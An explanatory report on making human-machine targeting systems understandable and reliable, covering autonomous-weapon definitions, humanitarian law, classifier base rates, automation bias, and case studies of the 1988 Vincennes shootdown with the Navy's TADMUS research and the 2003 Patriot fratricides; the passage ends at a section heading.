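# Research to make human-machine systems understandable and reliable for lethal-force decisions

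## How people and machines share a decision to use lethal force

A lethal-force decision is a choice to attack a person or object when people may die, and it includes identifying the target. People in modern armed forces seldom make these decisions without help from machines. Radars, cameras and software detect and classify possible targets, and some weapons then attack without further human action. Psychologists, engineers, computer scientists and lawyers have spent decades trying to make these human-machine systems easier to understand and less prone to error. Much of this work is in human factors, the study of how people perform with machines and how to design equipment, procedures and training to suit them. Other researchers build software that explains its outputs or develop ways to test weapons before armies field them.

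Much of the software that affects who gets killed does not itself fire weapons. Diplomats used to discuss military artificial intelligence (AI) almost entirely in terms of autonomous weapons, but *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications*, a survey by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), also covers command, intelligence analysis, logistics and training.

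### One attack, from detection to assessment

Suppose an army is looking for mobile rocket launchers in a district full of ordinary trucks. Drones film the roads, and software draws a box around each vehicle it finds in the video, a step called detection. The operator sees these boxes on a screen, but she does not see anything the cameras or the software missed.

Identification comes next. A classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort images into categories, marks each box "launcher" or "other", usually with a score. The operator sees the label, the score and perhaps a still image. She may reasonably but wrongly assume that the software processes the image much as she would. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) that image-recognition systems have no grasp of meaning or context, so they make errors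 no human would.

Someone then has to decide whether the vehicle is a lawful target, who is standing near it, and whether it would be better to wait. Software can rank the candidates, propose a munition and estimate the blast area, and the commander may see all of this as a single line in a list. Some of this output is much harder to check than the rest. The US Army War College's *From reliability to fit* points out that when software describes the present, a commander can base trust on the origin of the data, validation and performance across contexts. Those signs help least when the software predicts events or infers the enemy's intentions, because nobody can know in advance whether the output is true. A closer look could settle whether an object is a launcher, but people may still disagree after the event about whether it was about to fire.

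At the firing step, a person or the machine releases the weapon, and onboard guidance usually takes it to the target. The operator may be able to watch video until impact and divert the weapon, or may be able to do neither. To assess the strike, the drone takes new images of the target, which software can compare with the earlier ones. From above, a burnt truck can look much like a burnt launcher, so assessment can miss a mistaken identification and the strike can be recorded as a success, unless somebody has evidence from the ground.

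### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the loop

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system by two of these steps, as a weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting covers searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors and software match what they detect to a general target profile, so the user does not know the specific target, or exactly when and where the attack will come. This does not require sophisticated technology, and most such weapons in 2019 ran on simple rules.

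A decision-support system identifies, ranks or recommends, but leaves the decision to a person. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes a weapon that uses machine learning to detect and classify a target, then presents the result to an operator, who chooses whether to engage. She does not consider this weapon autonomous in itself. A 2017 survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which the ICRC cites, found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and 50 used automatic target recognition only to advise an operator. The ICRC also notes that a software upgrade could turn a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one, so the two groups are less distinct than these counts suggest.

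People in the field describe the human role by its relation to a control loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless the person watching it steps in to stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an attack once the weapon is active. Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, distinguishes more levels of control and discusses each in light of the psychology of human reasoning. This seems the better approach because the three labels leave out how much the person knows.

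Supervision on the loop is especially easy to overrate. According to the ICRC, it requires continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a working means of doing so, such as a permanent communication link. The supervisor is out of the loop if the enemy jams that link, and may be out of it in practice if the engagement lasts only a few seconds. Air-defence systems under human supervision have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them. Stopping a machine partway through a task can also be more dangerous than letting it continue, as when an autopilot returns control to a pilot who has lost track of what the aircraft is doing.

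### What the law requires of the person who decides

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out three duties under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, for those who plan and decide on attacks.

- **Distinction.** Attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians are off limits unless, and for as long as, they take a direct part in the fighting.
- **Proportionality.** Do not attack if the civilian harm you expect would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage you anticipate.
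- **Precaution.** Do what is feasible to verify the target and to choose means and timing that spare civilians, and call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is not what you thought or that the harm would be excessive.

Of the three rules, distinction seems the most suitable for a classifier, at least when the target is a launcher and not a person whose status depends on conduct. Proportionality compares expected civilian harm with expected military advantage, and both can change when a bus pulls up beside the launcher. The duty to take precautions lasts until the weapon lands. All three rules require foresight, so the machine's predictability matters legally. The ICRC argues that commanders will struggle to meet their obligations if they cannot foresee the consequences of activating a weapon. Article 36, a British campaign group, wants a treaty to prohibit systems that people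 cannot sufficiently understand. It argues that people cannot sufficiently predict such systems, and so cannot make decent legal judgements about them.

Persi Paoli and colleagues, by contrast, see some potential for AI to improve compliance by building detailed proportionality assessments into a commander's planning. They also report that states disagree on whether existing law is sufficient. Lawyers also have not settled how that law applies to opaque software. *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), a Lieber Institute essay that followed a US Cyber Command legal conference, asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome.

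There are two rival phrases for the standard of human involvement. Article 36 introduced "meaningful human control", and by May 2014 UNIDIR was convening experts to discuss it. Puscas finds this phrase more precise than references to loops or judgement because it refers to control over the critical decisions in the use of lethal force and indicates something about the quality of that control. She adds that practical and legal ambiguities remain. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the wording in the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09.

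The practical disagreement is largely about timing. A commander might study an area at dawn and release a weapon that circles over it and dives on any enemy radar that switches on. Under the American wording, she may well have exercised appropriate judgement, even though she does not know which radar the weapon will hit at noon. A supporter of meaningful control would ask what she could still learn about that particular attack and whether she could stop it. But the two positions are closer than their slogans suggest. According to a 2020 document of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, which Puscas quotes, effective control need not mean direct manual control and can come from limits on the weapon and on where armies use it. SIPRI (2020), writing with the ICRC, similarly proposed restricting the weapon's parameters and environment and keeping some human interaction during use.

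### Understandability, predictability and reliability

Both phrases presuppose that the person knows something about the machine. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2020) separates two kinds of knowledge. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if people can grasp the reasons for its behavior. When UNIDIR published the study, it conceded in *Mystery Machines* (2020) that the terms were still significantly ambiguous when applied to intelligent systems, and that it was unclear how to measure and enforce suitable thresholds.

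Reliability is a third property, which the ICRC treats as a measure of how often a system fails. That rate has to be given for stated conditions, and *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* adds that one should ask whether a system is reliable for a given task in the hands of a given user. Understandability also varies with the user. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) discusses what the sociologist Jenna Burrell calls opacity as technical illiteracy, where a system is opaque because of what the user has never learned. An engineer may be able to follow a program that the crew cannot.

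A system can be reliable without being understandable, and the reverse. A deep neural network might label launchers correctly 99 times in 100 while not even its designers can trace how it reached a given label. Engineers can attach an explanation to the network, but the explanation is another model. In the surrogate method, which Marijan (2025) describes in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, engineers fit something simple, such as a short decision tree, to the network's predictions. The tree is readable, but it only approximates the network, and some scholars call what the user gains from it "ersatz understanding". By contrast, anyone can understand the rule "flag any vehicle over ten metres long that moves at night", but on most roads it would be wrong most of the time.

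A reliable weapon can still be unpredictable. The ICRC's example is the anti-personnel landmine, which may go off every time something above a certain weight presses on it. Its mechanism is well understood, but whoever lays it doesn't know who will step on it or when. The ICRC calls knowledge of the mechanism predictability in the narrow sense and knowledge of the outcome predictability in the broad sense. All autonomous weapons lack some of the broad kind because the environment triggers them, and machine learning can take away the narrow kind too. An unreliable system can also be predictable, because, as Doyle, Tucci and colleagues (2022) observe in *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues*, failure can be predictable. A camera that always fails in fog is unreliable in a foggy country, but a crew that knows this can plan around it.

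The difference between reliability and understandability matters to an operator judging a single case, because a reliability figure describes thousands of past cases and does not show whether this one is an exception. The figure may also no longer apply if conditions change. Doyle and colleagues describe dataset shift, also known as distribution shift, in which engineers train a system on data from one set of conditions and users apply it in another. A classifier trained on summer images may do worse in snow and still report equally high confidence. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) concludes that nobody can be completely confident how an opaque system will behave in a particular deployment. Large language models, the text-generating systems that some militaries are considering for decision support, add to the difficulty. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), their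 behaviour is hard to anticipate even when they function as designed, and they often detect patterns where none exist.

### Why an accurate classifier can be wrong half the time it raises an alarm

A good test score can be misleading even when objects look the same in the field as they did in testing. Suppose the district in the earlier example holds 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. The classifier detects 99% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles.

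| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launchers | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 198 | 9,802 | 10,000 |

The classifier is right about 9,900 of the 10,000 vehicles, so its makers can truthfully call it 99% accurate. But the operator sees only the 198 alarms, and half of them are false. This happens because 1% of the 9,900 vehicles that should not trigger an alarm is 99 vehicles, the same number as 99% of the 100 that should.

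In general, if a share *p* of all objects are real targets, the classifier detects a share *d* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the share of alarms that are correct is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Here *d* is 0.99 while *f* and *p* are both 0.01, which gives one half. The result depends heavily on *p*, which describes the district rather than the software. If the developers tested on a set of images in which half showed launchers, 99% of the alarms in the test were correct. If the army destroys most of the launchers and 10 remain among 10,000 vehicles, only about 9% of the alarms are correct, even though the software has not changed. For 90% of alarms to be correct with 100 launchers present, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.11%.

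### What a human check can and cannot correct

Having a person review every alarm is the obvious remedy, but it will probably prevent fewer wrongful strikes than the reviewer's own error rate suggests. Suppose that, working alone on a random sample of vehicles, she would mistake 5% of ordinary trucks for launchers. If her errors were independent of the machine's, about five of the 99 false alarms would still lead to wrongful strikes. Her errors are probably not independent, because she sees only the trucks that the software mistook for launchers. It quite possibly did so because of a long tube on the back or a tarpaulin over an odd shape, and the same features may fool her. She is probably looking at the same image as well. She also cannot catch the launcher that the software missed, because it never reaches her screen.

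The machine's label also affects the operator. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, and the ICRC counts it among the well-known problems of human supervision. It also lists the "moral buffer", in which operators shift responsibility for the act onto the machine as though it were a legitimate authority. Workload presumably adds to both problems. At one minute each, checking 198 alarms takes more than three hours, and the launchers can move in that time.

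Puscas lists both under-trust and over-trust as risks, so telling the reviewer to be more sceptical does not solve the problem. A reviewer who rejects all 198 alarms spares 99 trucks but leaves 99 launchers free to fire. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the machine's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measuring it requires two figures, the share of correct alarms that the reviewer accepts and the share of false ones that she rejects. Her overall rate of agreement with the machine is not enough, because a reviewer who approved 99 alarms by tossing a coin would agree with it as often as one who picked out the 99 real launchers. Later experiments on trust in machine advice try to measure how close people come to appropriate reliance.

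To do better than a coin flip, the reviewer needs information that separates the good alarms from the bad ones. This could be a view from another angle, a report from someone on the road, or ten more minutes of video that shows people unloading furniture from the supposed launcher. An explanation from the software might also help if it accurately reflects the computation and she has time to read it, though Puscas cautions that such displays add their own complexities and can compromise human control. If she has only the label, the score and the same still image, she has little basis for disagreeing.

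## The US Navy's research after the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner, on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis system, a combination of radar, computers and displays, recorded the flight second by second, so investigators could compare it with what the crew believed. They published the comparison in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after the rear admiral who led the inquiry. The report is the American military's account of its own conduct, and the investigators never obtained the flight recorder from Iran, but the ship's tapes contradict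 the crew on both the aircraft's altitude and its identity.

### Seven minutes in the combat information centre

The Vincennes and another warship opened fire on Iranian gunboats at 0643 GMT and were still fighting them four minutes later, when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian air force also used. Intelligence reports had warned of F-14s there and of possible attacks around the American holiday weekend. Regional orders required crews to label every aircraft coming out of Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", so an operator gave the airliner's track (the system's record of one detected object) that label as soon as it crossed the coast.

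The label became "F-14" largely because of how one console worked. Aircraft carry transponders that answer coded radio queries. Flight 655's transponder replied only in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use, with the code its control tower had assigned. But the identification supervisor also saw a reply in Mode II, with a code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner's symbol as it left the airfield, and presumably thought his console was still querying that aircraft as it approached. But the console's range gate, which sets the distance from which it accepts replies, stayed over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds instead of moving with the symbol. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far, and the investigators thought a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the Mode II reply.

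Aegis's main computer never stored a Mode II reply for this track. But the supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and a second operator tagged the symbol "F-14" on the large screens that the captain and his senior officers were watching. One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody seems to have checked further. Around the same time, a round jammed in one of the ship's guns. The ship was moving at 30 knots and turned so hard to aim the other gun that books and loose equipment fell off the consoles.

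Rogers asked permission to fire at 20 nautical miles, but held fire at that distance because the ship had detected no radar emissions to confirm that the aircraft was a fighter. About 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, a petty officer who helped to maintain the air picture began calling out that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed. The large screens could not display altitude. The console directly in front of Rogers's chief adviser on air defence showed the altitude rising, but the adviser passed on the petty officer's report without checking the console. Rogers turned the firing key at 0654:05. Two missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds later, at 13,500 feet.

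### Rival explanations for the wrong altitude

The tapes show a steady climb, yet several crew members remembered a descent. Here are some of their recollections beside the recorded values.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Altitude a crew member recalled (feet) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 | over 12,000 | 7,800 |

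The remembered altitudes are too high for the early part of the flight and too low for the later part, so together they describe a descent when the aircraft was climbing. Some of this error may be hindsight, since the investigators traced one man's memory of 7,800 feet to the altitude of the falling aircraft 33 seconds after the missile struck.

Because the tapes and the testimony differed so much, Fogarty asked for a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's medical corps. They proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new data to fit. The petty officer was certain that an F-14 was approaching and ignoring warnings, and a descent would have been consistent with an attack. This explanation is plausible, but the medical officers arrived after the hearings had closed, and there are simpler ones. Fogarty thought the petty officer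 might have confused range with altitude on his read-out, or called out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes. Either mistake could have made the aircraft seem to descend, because its range was falling.

Someone may also have looked up the wrong aircraft. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, then adopted 4131, the number that the frigate USS Sides had given it. About three minutes before the launch, a British warship reported a friendly strike aircraft, more than 100 miles away, under the discarded number 4474. An operator on the Vincennes called up that track for five seconds. The strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that crew members later attributed to the airliner, whose actual speed was about 380. The investigators found that no two aircraft had shared a number on the data link at the same time, but someone could still have used the old number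 by mistake.

The Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same airliner. Her captain noted its altitude as 11,000 feet, judged it no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. Some of his crew thought it was civilian. This suggests that the data were readable, but the comparison with the Vincennes is imperfect because the aircraft was not heading for the Sides, and the Sides was not exchanging fire with gunboats.

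### Whether correct reports would have saved the airliner

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about this. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his ship's computers. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that report was unlikely to have been decisive on its own. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy that was approaching the ship and not answering warnings. He added that even at 13,000 feet it could have attacked within the next nine miles.

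If Crowe was right, a better altitude display would probably not have been enough. The rule that made every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy and the nine radio warnings may have mattered more. Fogarty found the warnings' standard wording ambiguous because it did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. He also thought the airliner's crew were probably too busy with air traffic control to be listening to the emergency frequency. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf, while Iranian fighters had rarely attacked ships since August 1986. On an ordinary day, an aircraft approaching a warship was therefore far more likely to be an airliner than an attacker, though a gun battle below must have raised the odds of an attack.

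All three officers still wanted work on the crews and the displays. Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the large screens, making the range gate follow the selected track, and studying stress among crews on such ships. Crist suggested measuring human performance in simulated battles. Crowe accepted that Aegis had performed as designed, but asked for more "human engineering" so that a captain could find crucial information without switching between displays. The Pentagon cleared the captain and crew but, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, faulted one officer for not adequately verifying what he told Rogers. However, a Department of Defense memorandum ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure that Crist had reported.

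### TADMUS and its theory of expert decisions

The Navy's research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), ran through most of the 1990s. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study* (Riffenburgh, 1991) describes it as a joint effort by naval laboratories in San Diego and Orlando under the Office of Naval Technology. The Office of Naval Research later sponsored it. Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas gathered its findings in *Making decisions under stress* (1998), which covers training, simulation, decision support and display design.

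In 1987 the captain of the frigate USS Stark decided that an approaching Iraqi aircraft was no threat, and members of his crew died when it attacked. In *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) name the Stark and the USS Vincennes, which shot down Flight 655, as the impetus for the Navy's TADMUS program. The researchers therefore could not simply make crews slower to fire, since that would have made attacks like the one on the Stark more likely to succeed.

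Earlier decision aids mostly followed classical decision theory, in which a person lists the options, weights the criteria, scores each option on each criterion and picks the highest total. Few captains could do this in the time Rogers had. The TADMUS researchers turned to "naturalistic" decision theory, which came from watching experienced people such as firefighters and hospital staff at work. In psychologist Gary Klein's version, called recognition-primed decision making, an expert matches the features of a situation to a pattern in memory, recalls a response that usually works for that pattern, and checks whether it is feasible before acting. When the facts conflict, people instead build stories to explain them and act on the one that fits best.

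Interviews and task analyses on Aegis ships seemed to support this. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that feature matching accounted for 87% of the information exchanges involved in assessing a situation, and story building for 12%. When officers chose an action, they recognised a tactic that fitted the rules of engagement in 94% of cases.

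These figures describe how officers decide, but they don't measure how often the officers are right. The crew of the Vincennes also recognised a pattern quickly, and they misidentified the aircraft. Recognition presumably works best when people have met many similar cases and learned how each turned out, but the Vincennes had never been in combat before that morning. The features officers rely on can also be ambiguous. Hutchins and colleagues explain that an aircraft above 20,000 feet is generally not a threat and one below 10,000 feet is more likely to be, but altitudes in between are little help in judging the threat. Flight 655 had clearance to climb to 14,000 feet, so its altitude would have been ambiguous even if everyone had read it correctly.

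Officers in early simulator sessions made several of the errors seen in 1988. They confused similar track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a track regardless of what they learned later. Most of the recorded errors were omissions, such as failing to take a defensive measure in time.

### A display that argued both sides

The San Diego group built a prototype for the two people who decide whether to fire, the commanding officer and the tactical action officer. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison) distinguishes a command display, which gives the user instructions, from a status display, which shows what is known. The group chose mainly a status display, because an officer instructed to engage would want to work back through the reasons anyway. Officers who tried early versions also asked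 for access to the raw data. The researchers tested a version with six modules.

| Module | Contents | Problem it addressed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Track summary | Current position, course, speed and altitude, plus the system's reading of the track as threat or non-threat | Key figures that were hard to find |
| Track history | A plot of the track's movements, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's own | Having to remember old values to notice a change |
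| Response manager | Planned actions as bars on a range scale, showing the earliest and latest useful moment for each | Forgotten warnings and defensive steps |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against a reading of the track, and the assumptions behind it | Clinging to a first impression |
| Comparison to normal values | Colour-coded matches between the track's data and those of typical threats and non-threats | Comparing features from memory |
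| Track priority list and alerts | Tracks that needed attention, in order of urgency | Neglecting one track while absorbed in another |

The basis for assessment module is the one most relevant to the mistake of 1988. Had it been running on the Vincennes, it might have listed the military airfield, the course towards the ship and the unanswered warnings as evidence for "threat". The evidence against would have included the steady climb, the position inside a commercial air corridor, the Mode III code and the absence of fighter radar. To accept "threat", the officer would have had to assume that an F-14 was flying with its radar off, carrying a weapon it could use against a ship, and climbing before its attack, whereas "non-threat" required only the assumption that a busy pilot was not listening to the emergency frequency.

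A crew that sets out its assumptions in this way can also see what to check next. Morrison and colleagues give the example of sending a friendly aircraft to see whether a suspect aircraft is armed, though on 3 July no American fighter was close enough to do this.

The module's explanation accurately reflected how the system had reached its assessment, because it listed the same data the system had used, and each item pointed to one of a few fixed conclusions. Neural networks provide no such list, which makes their outputs harder to explain accurately, and DARPA's Explainable AI programme later took up this problem. The module could still present false data, however. If the stray Mode II reply had entered the system's data, the module would have listed it as evidence of a threat.

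### Training the team around the display

A display for two officers could not correct everything that went wrong among the crew. The main voice circuit on the Vincennes was overloaded, and operators did not always follow the standard procedures for using it. The petty officer apparently took a leading role because he thought the officer coordinating air defence was weak. That officer had qualified only through on-the-job training, and in the last minute or so he pressed "engage" four times while the system was prompting him to select a weapon.

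The Orlando laboratory worked on training. Cannon-Bowers and Salas discuss training for both individuals and teams, and emphasize preparing individuals to work in complex teams. One product of the laboratory's work was the TADMUS Integrated Trainer, which McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe as an interactive, self-paced system for teaching the facts and procedures of tactical decision making. They explain that smaller budgets and crews, along with more overseas operations, had moved training onto ships. Self-paced lessons suit that setting, but it is less clear how they would teach a person working alone at a screen to question a shouted report from a trusted colleague.

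Fogarty had addressed the actual problem more closely by proposing that some target drones in live missile exercises fly airliner profiles and transmit airliner transponder codes. If every incoming target in training is hostile, crews probably learn to expect hostile targets.

### The trial with eight teams

Morrison and colleagues tested the display with eight expert Navy teams in a simulated combat information centre. Each team ran four scenarios, two with its existing displays alone and two with the prototype added, for a total of 32 runs. The researchers varied the order of scenarios and conditions to balance out practice effects, and gave every team two practice runs. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many tracks, little time and much ambiguity about who was hostile.

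Experts observed the officers once a minute, and in 66% of the observations the officers were looking at the new display. At set points the researchers asked each team which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the display identified significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through the scenarios, but not late, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious by then. They were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. Communication fell overall, and teams with the display had less need to tell each other basic sensor data. The officers rated the display's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7.

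These results are encouraging, and the design was reasonable because each team served as its own comparison, but the sample was small and some of the evidence is weak. The drop in messages about sensor data was barely significant at the 5% level, with a test statistic of 2.16 against a threshold of about 2.13 for 15 degrees of freedom. That many degrees of freedom implies 16 paired observations from only eight teams, so the observations were probably not all independent. The researchers lacked the resources to test the modules separately, so the trial does not show whether the basis for assessment helped. Officers said it would help them avoid attacking friendly and neutral aircraft, and found it helpful when they had time to spare, but they mostly used the summary, history and response modules, which suit fast decisions.

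A more serious gap is that the paper does not report how many friendly or neutral aircraft teams fired on. Its clearest behavioural result is that teams took more defensive action against real threats, which is more relevant to the Stark than to the Vincennes. The display did not change the number of tracks that teams warned or illuminated with fire-control radar. Several experts argued that a commander who understands the situation well might rightly avoid such provocative steps, but if so, this measure is not evidence for or against the display.

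Measuring the display's effect on wrongful attacks would have required a much larger trial. If teams without the display fired on a civilian aircraft in one run out of 20, the chance of seeing no such error in 16 independent runs would be 0.95^16, or about 44%. The trial could easily have shown no difference even if the display eliminated the error.

### From the simulator to a ship in combat

The full display seems to have remained a prototype for the rest of the programme. In 1996 Morrison and colleagues were testing a second version, which dropped the unpopular comparison to normal values and linked the modules to a map. It also had a small arrow to show whether an aircraft was climbing, level or descending. Crowe had suggested showing this in 1988, but eight years later users of conventional systems still had to infer it. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS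 Decision Support System and Training*, set out plans for a last phase that would study the display and the training together. *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Decision Support System*, Schmorrow's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, was still examining the display's usability in September 1998. These sources do not establish that the complete display entered service, though individual ideas may have reached the fleet by other routes.

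The programme nevertheless set a higher standard of evidence than many later systems have met. Salmon, Stanton and colleagues (2010), in *Decisions, Decisions ... and Even More Decisions*, complain that people often claim benefits for military decision aids without appropriate scientific testing. They observed a live field trial of a land-warfare system. A field trial is closer to real operations than a simulator, although participants don't have to fear a real attack.

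Some of the TADMUS gains would probably carry over to combat. Stress tends to reduce working memory, so a plot that spares an officer from remembering old altitudes should be at least as useful on a ship under fire. It is less clear whether a frightened crew would read the evidence against a threat. Crist estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to decide. The better opportunity to consider that evidence came about four minutes before the launch, when the F-14 label first appeared and one officer questioned it.

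The simulator also left out the kind of error that began the chain of events on the Vincennes. It fed data from the scenario generator straight into the display, whereas a ship would have to combine readings from separate sensors and decide which aircraft each one belonged to. The trial therefore tested how officers handle ambiguous data that the system has assigned to the right track, but not whether they would catch a false identification by the equipment itself, a problem that Patriot missile crews faced in 2003.

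## US Army research on Patriot missile crews after the 2003 shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. In both cases the equipment had reported a nonexistent incoming missile, a kind of error the Navy had left out of its simulator trial. After several boards of inquiry investigated, the Army asked its own psychologists why the crews had believed the false reports.

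Patriot is the Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects objects, and its software classifies them as, for example, aircraft or ballistic missiles. Two people in a van watch the results, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several vans. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In 2003 the crews' main task was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions, but they had no general air-defence role.

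### The Tornado that matched a missile's profile

Early on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The symbol on the crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The battery queried the aircraft's transponder through the identification friend or foe (IFF) system and received no reply, so the crew fired, killing both men aboard.

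The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry into the shootdown. Patriot's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were based on such missiles from around the world, and were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system also had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the aircraft from being classified as a missile.

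The crew had few other ways to identify aircraft. Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded the codes into the battery's equipment. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although an IFF set without power might not have responded in Mode 1 either. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the surrounding airspace.

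However, they could have waited. The board put the decision time at about one minute, and thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds for the same engagement. The two figures may measure different intervals. The difference matters because a crew might get an answer over the radio in a minute, but would be unlikely to get one in 10 seconds.

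US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules, the firing doctrine and the crew's training among the contributory factors.

### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

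On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported that the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, described the battery as "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system".

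It is much less clear how the Patriot had classified the F-16. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, the battery locked on in preparation for firing. StrategyPage (2003) claims, without citing a source, that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the system on automatic, and that the software apparently picked up the F-16's IFF signal. If the crew had taken cover, nobody was at the screens to check the classification, however much time there was. Central Command said it was investigating, but the Defense Science Board's public summary gives no cause for this incident.

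Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes an analyst named Lambeth on other aircrews who had to manoeuvre hard and call radar aircraft for help after a Patriot locked on to them.

### The F/A-18 and the order to make launchers ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could launch until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution failed on 2 April. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he did not know or had forgotten,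 and the first available launcher fired.

The interceptor was a PAC-3, a new type that uses its own seeker as it approaches the target. There was no ballistic missile for the seeker to find, but a Navy F/A-18 was nearby, and the interceptor hit it. UPI (2003) reported that the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, had named American Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last email home.

Other operators had not corrected the mistake. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports Central Command's finding that crews at two batteries and a command centre all took the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. The three groups may all have been looking at products of the same interference, in which case their agreement was weak evidence. In Hawley's account, unlike Central Command's, the track did not come from the F/A-18 at all. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain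 that they had engaged an aircraft. He does not say how long they had, but he notes that ballistic-missile engagements are often too short for a crew to get permission from the Air Force.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it believed there was enough evidence after launch to abort the interceptor. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight bias. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its report and decided that no disciplinary action was warranted, as Ricks also reports.

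### Millions of chances to make a rare mistake

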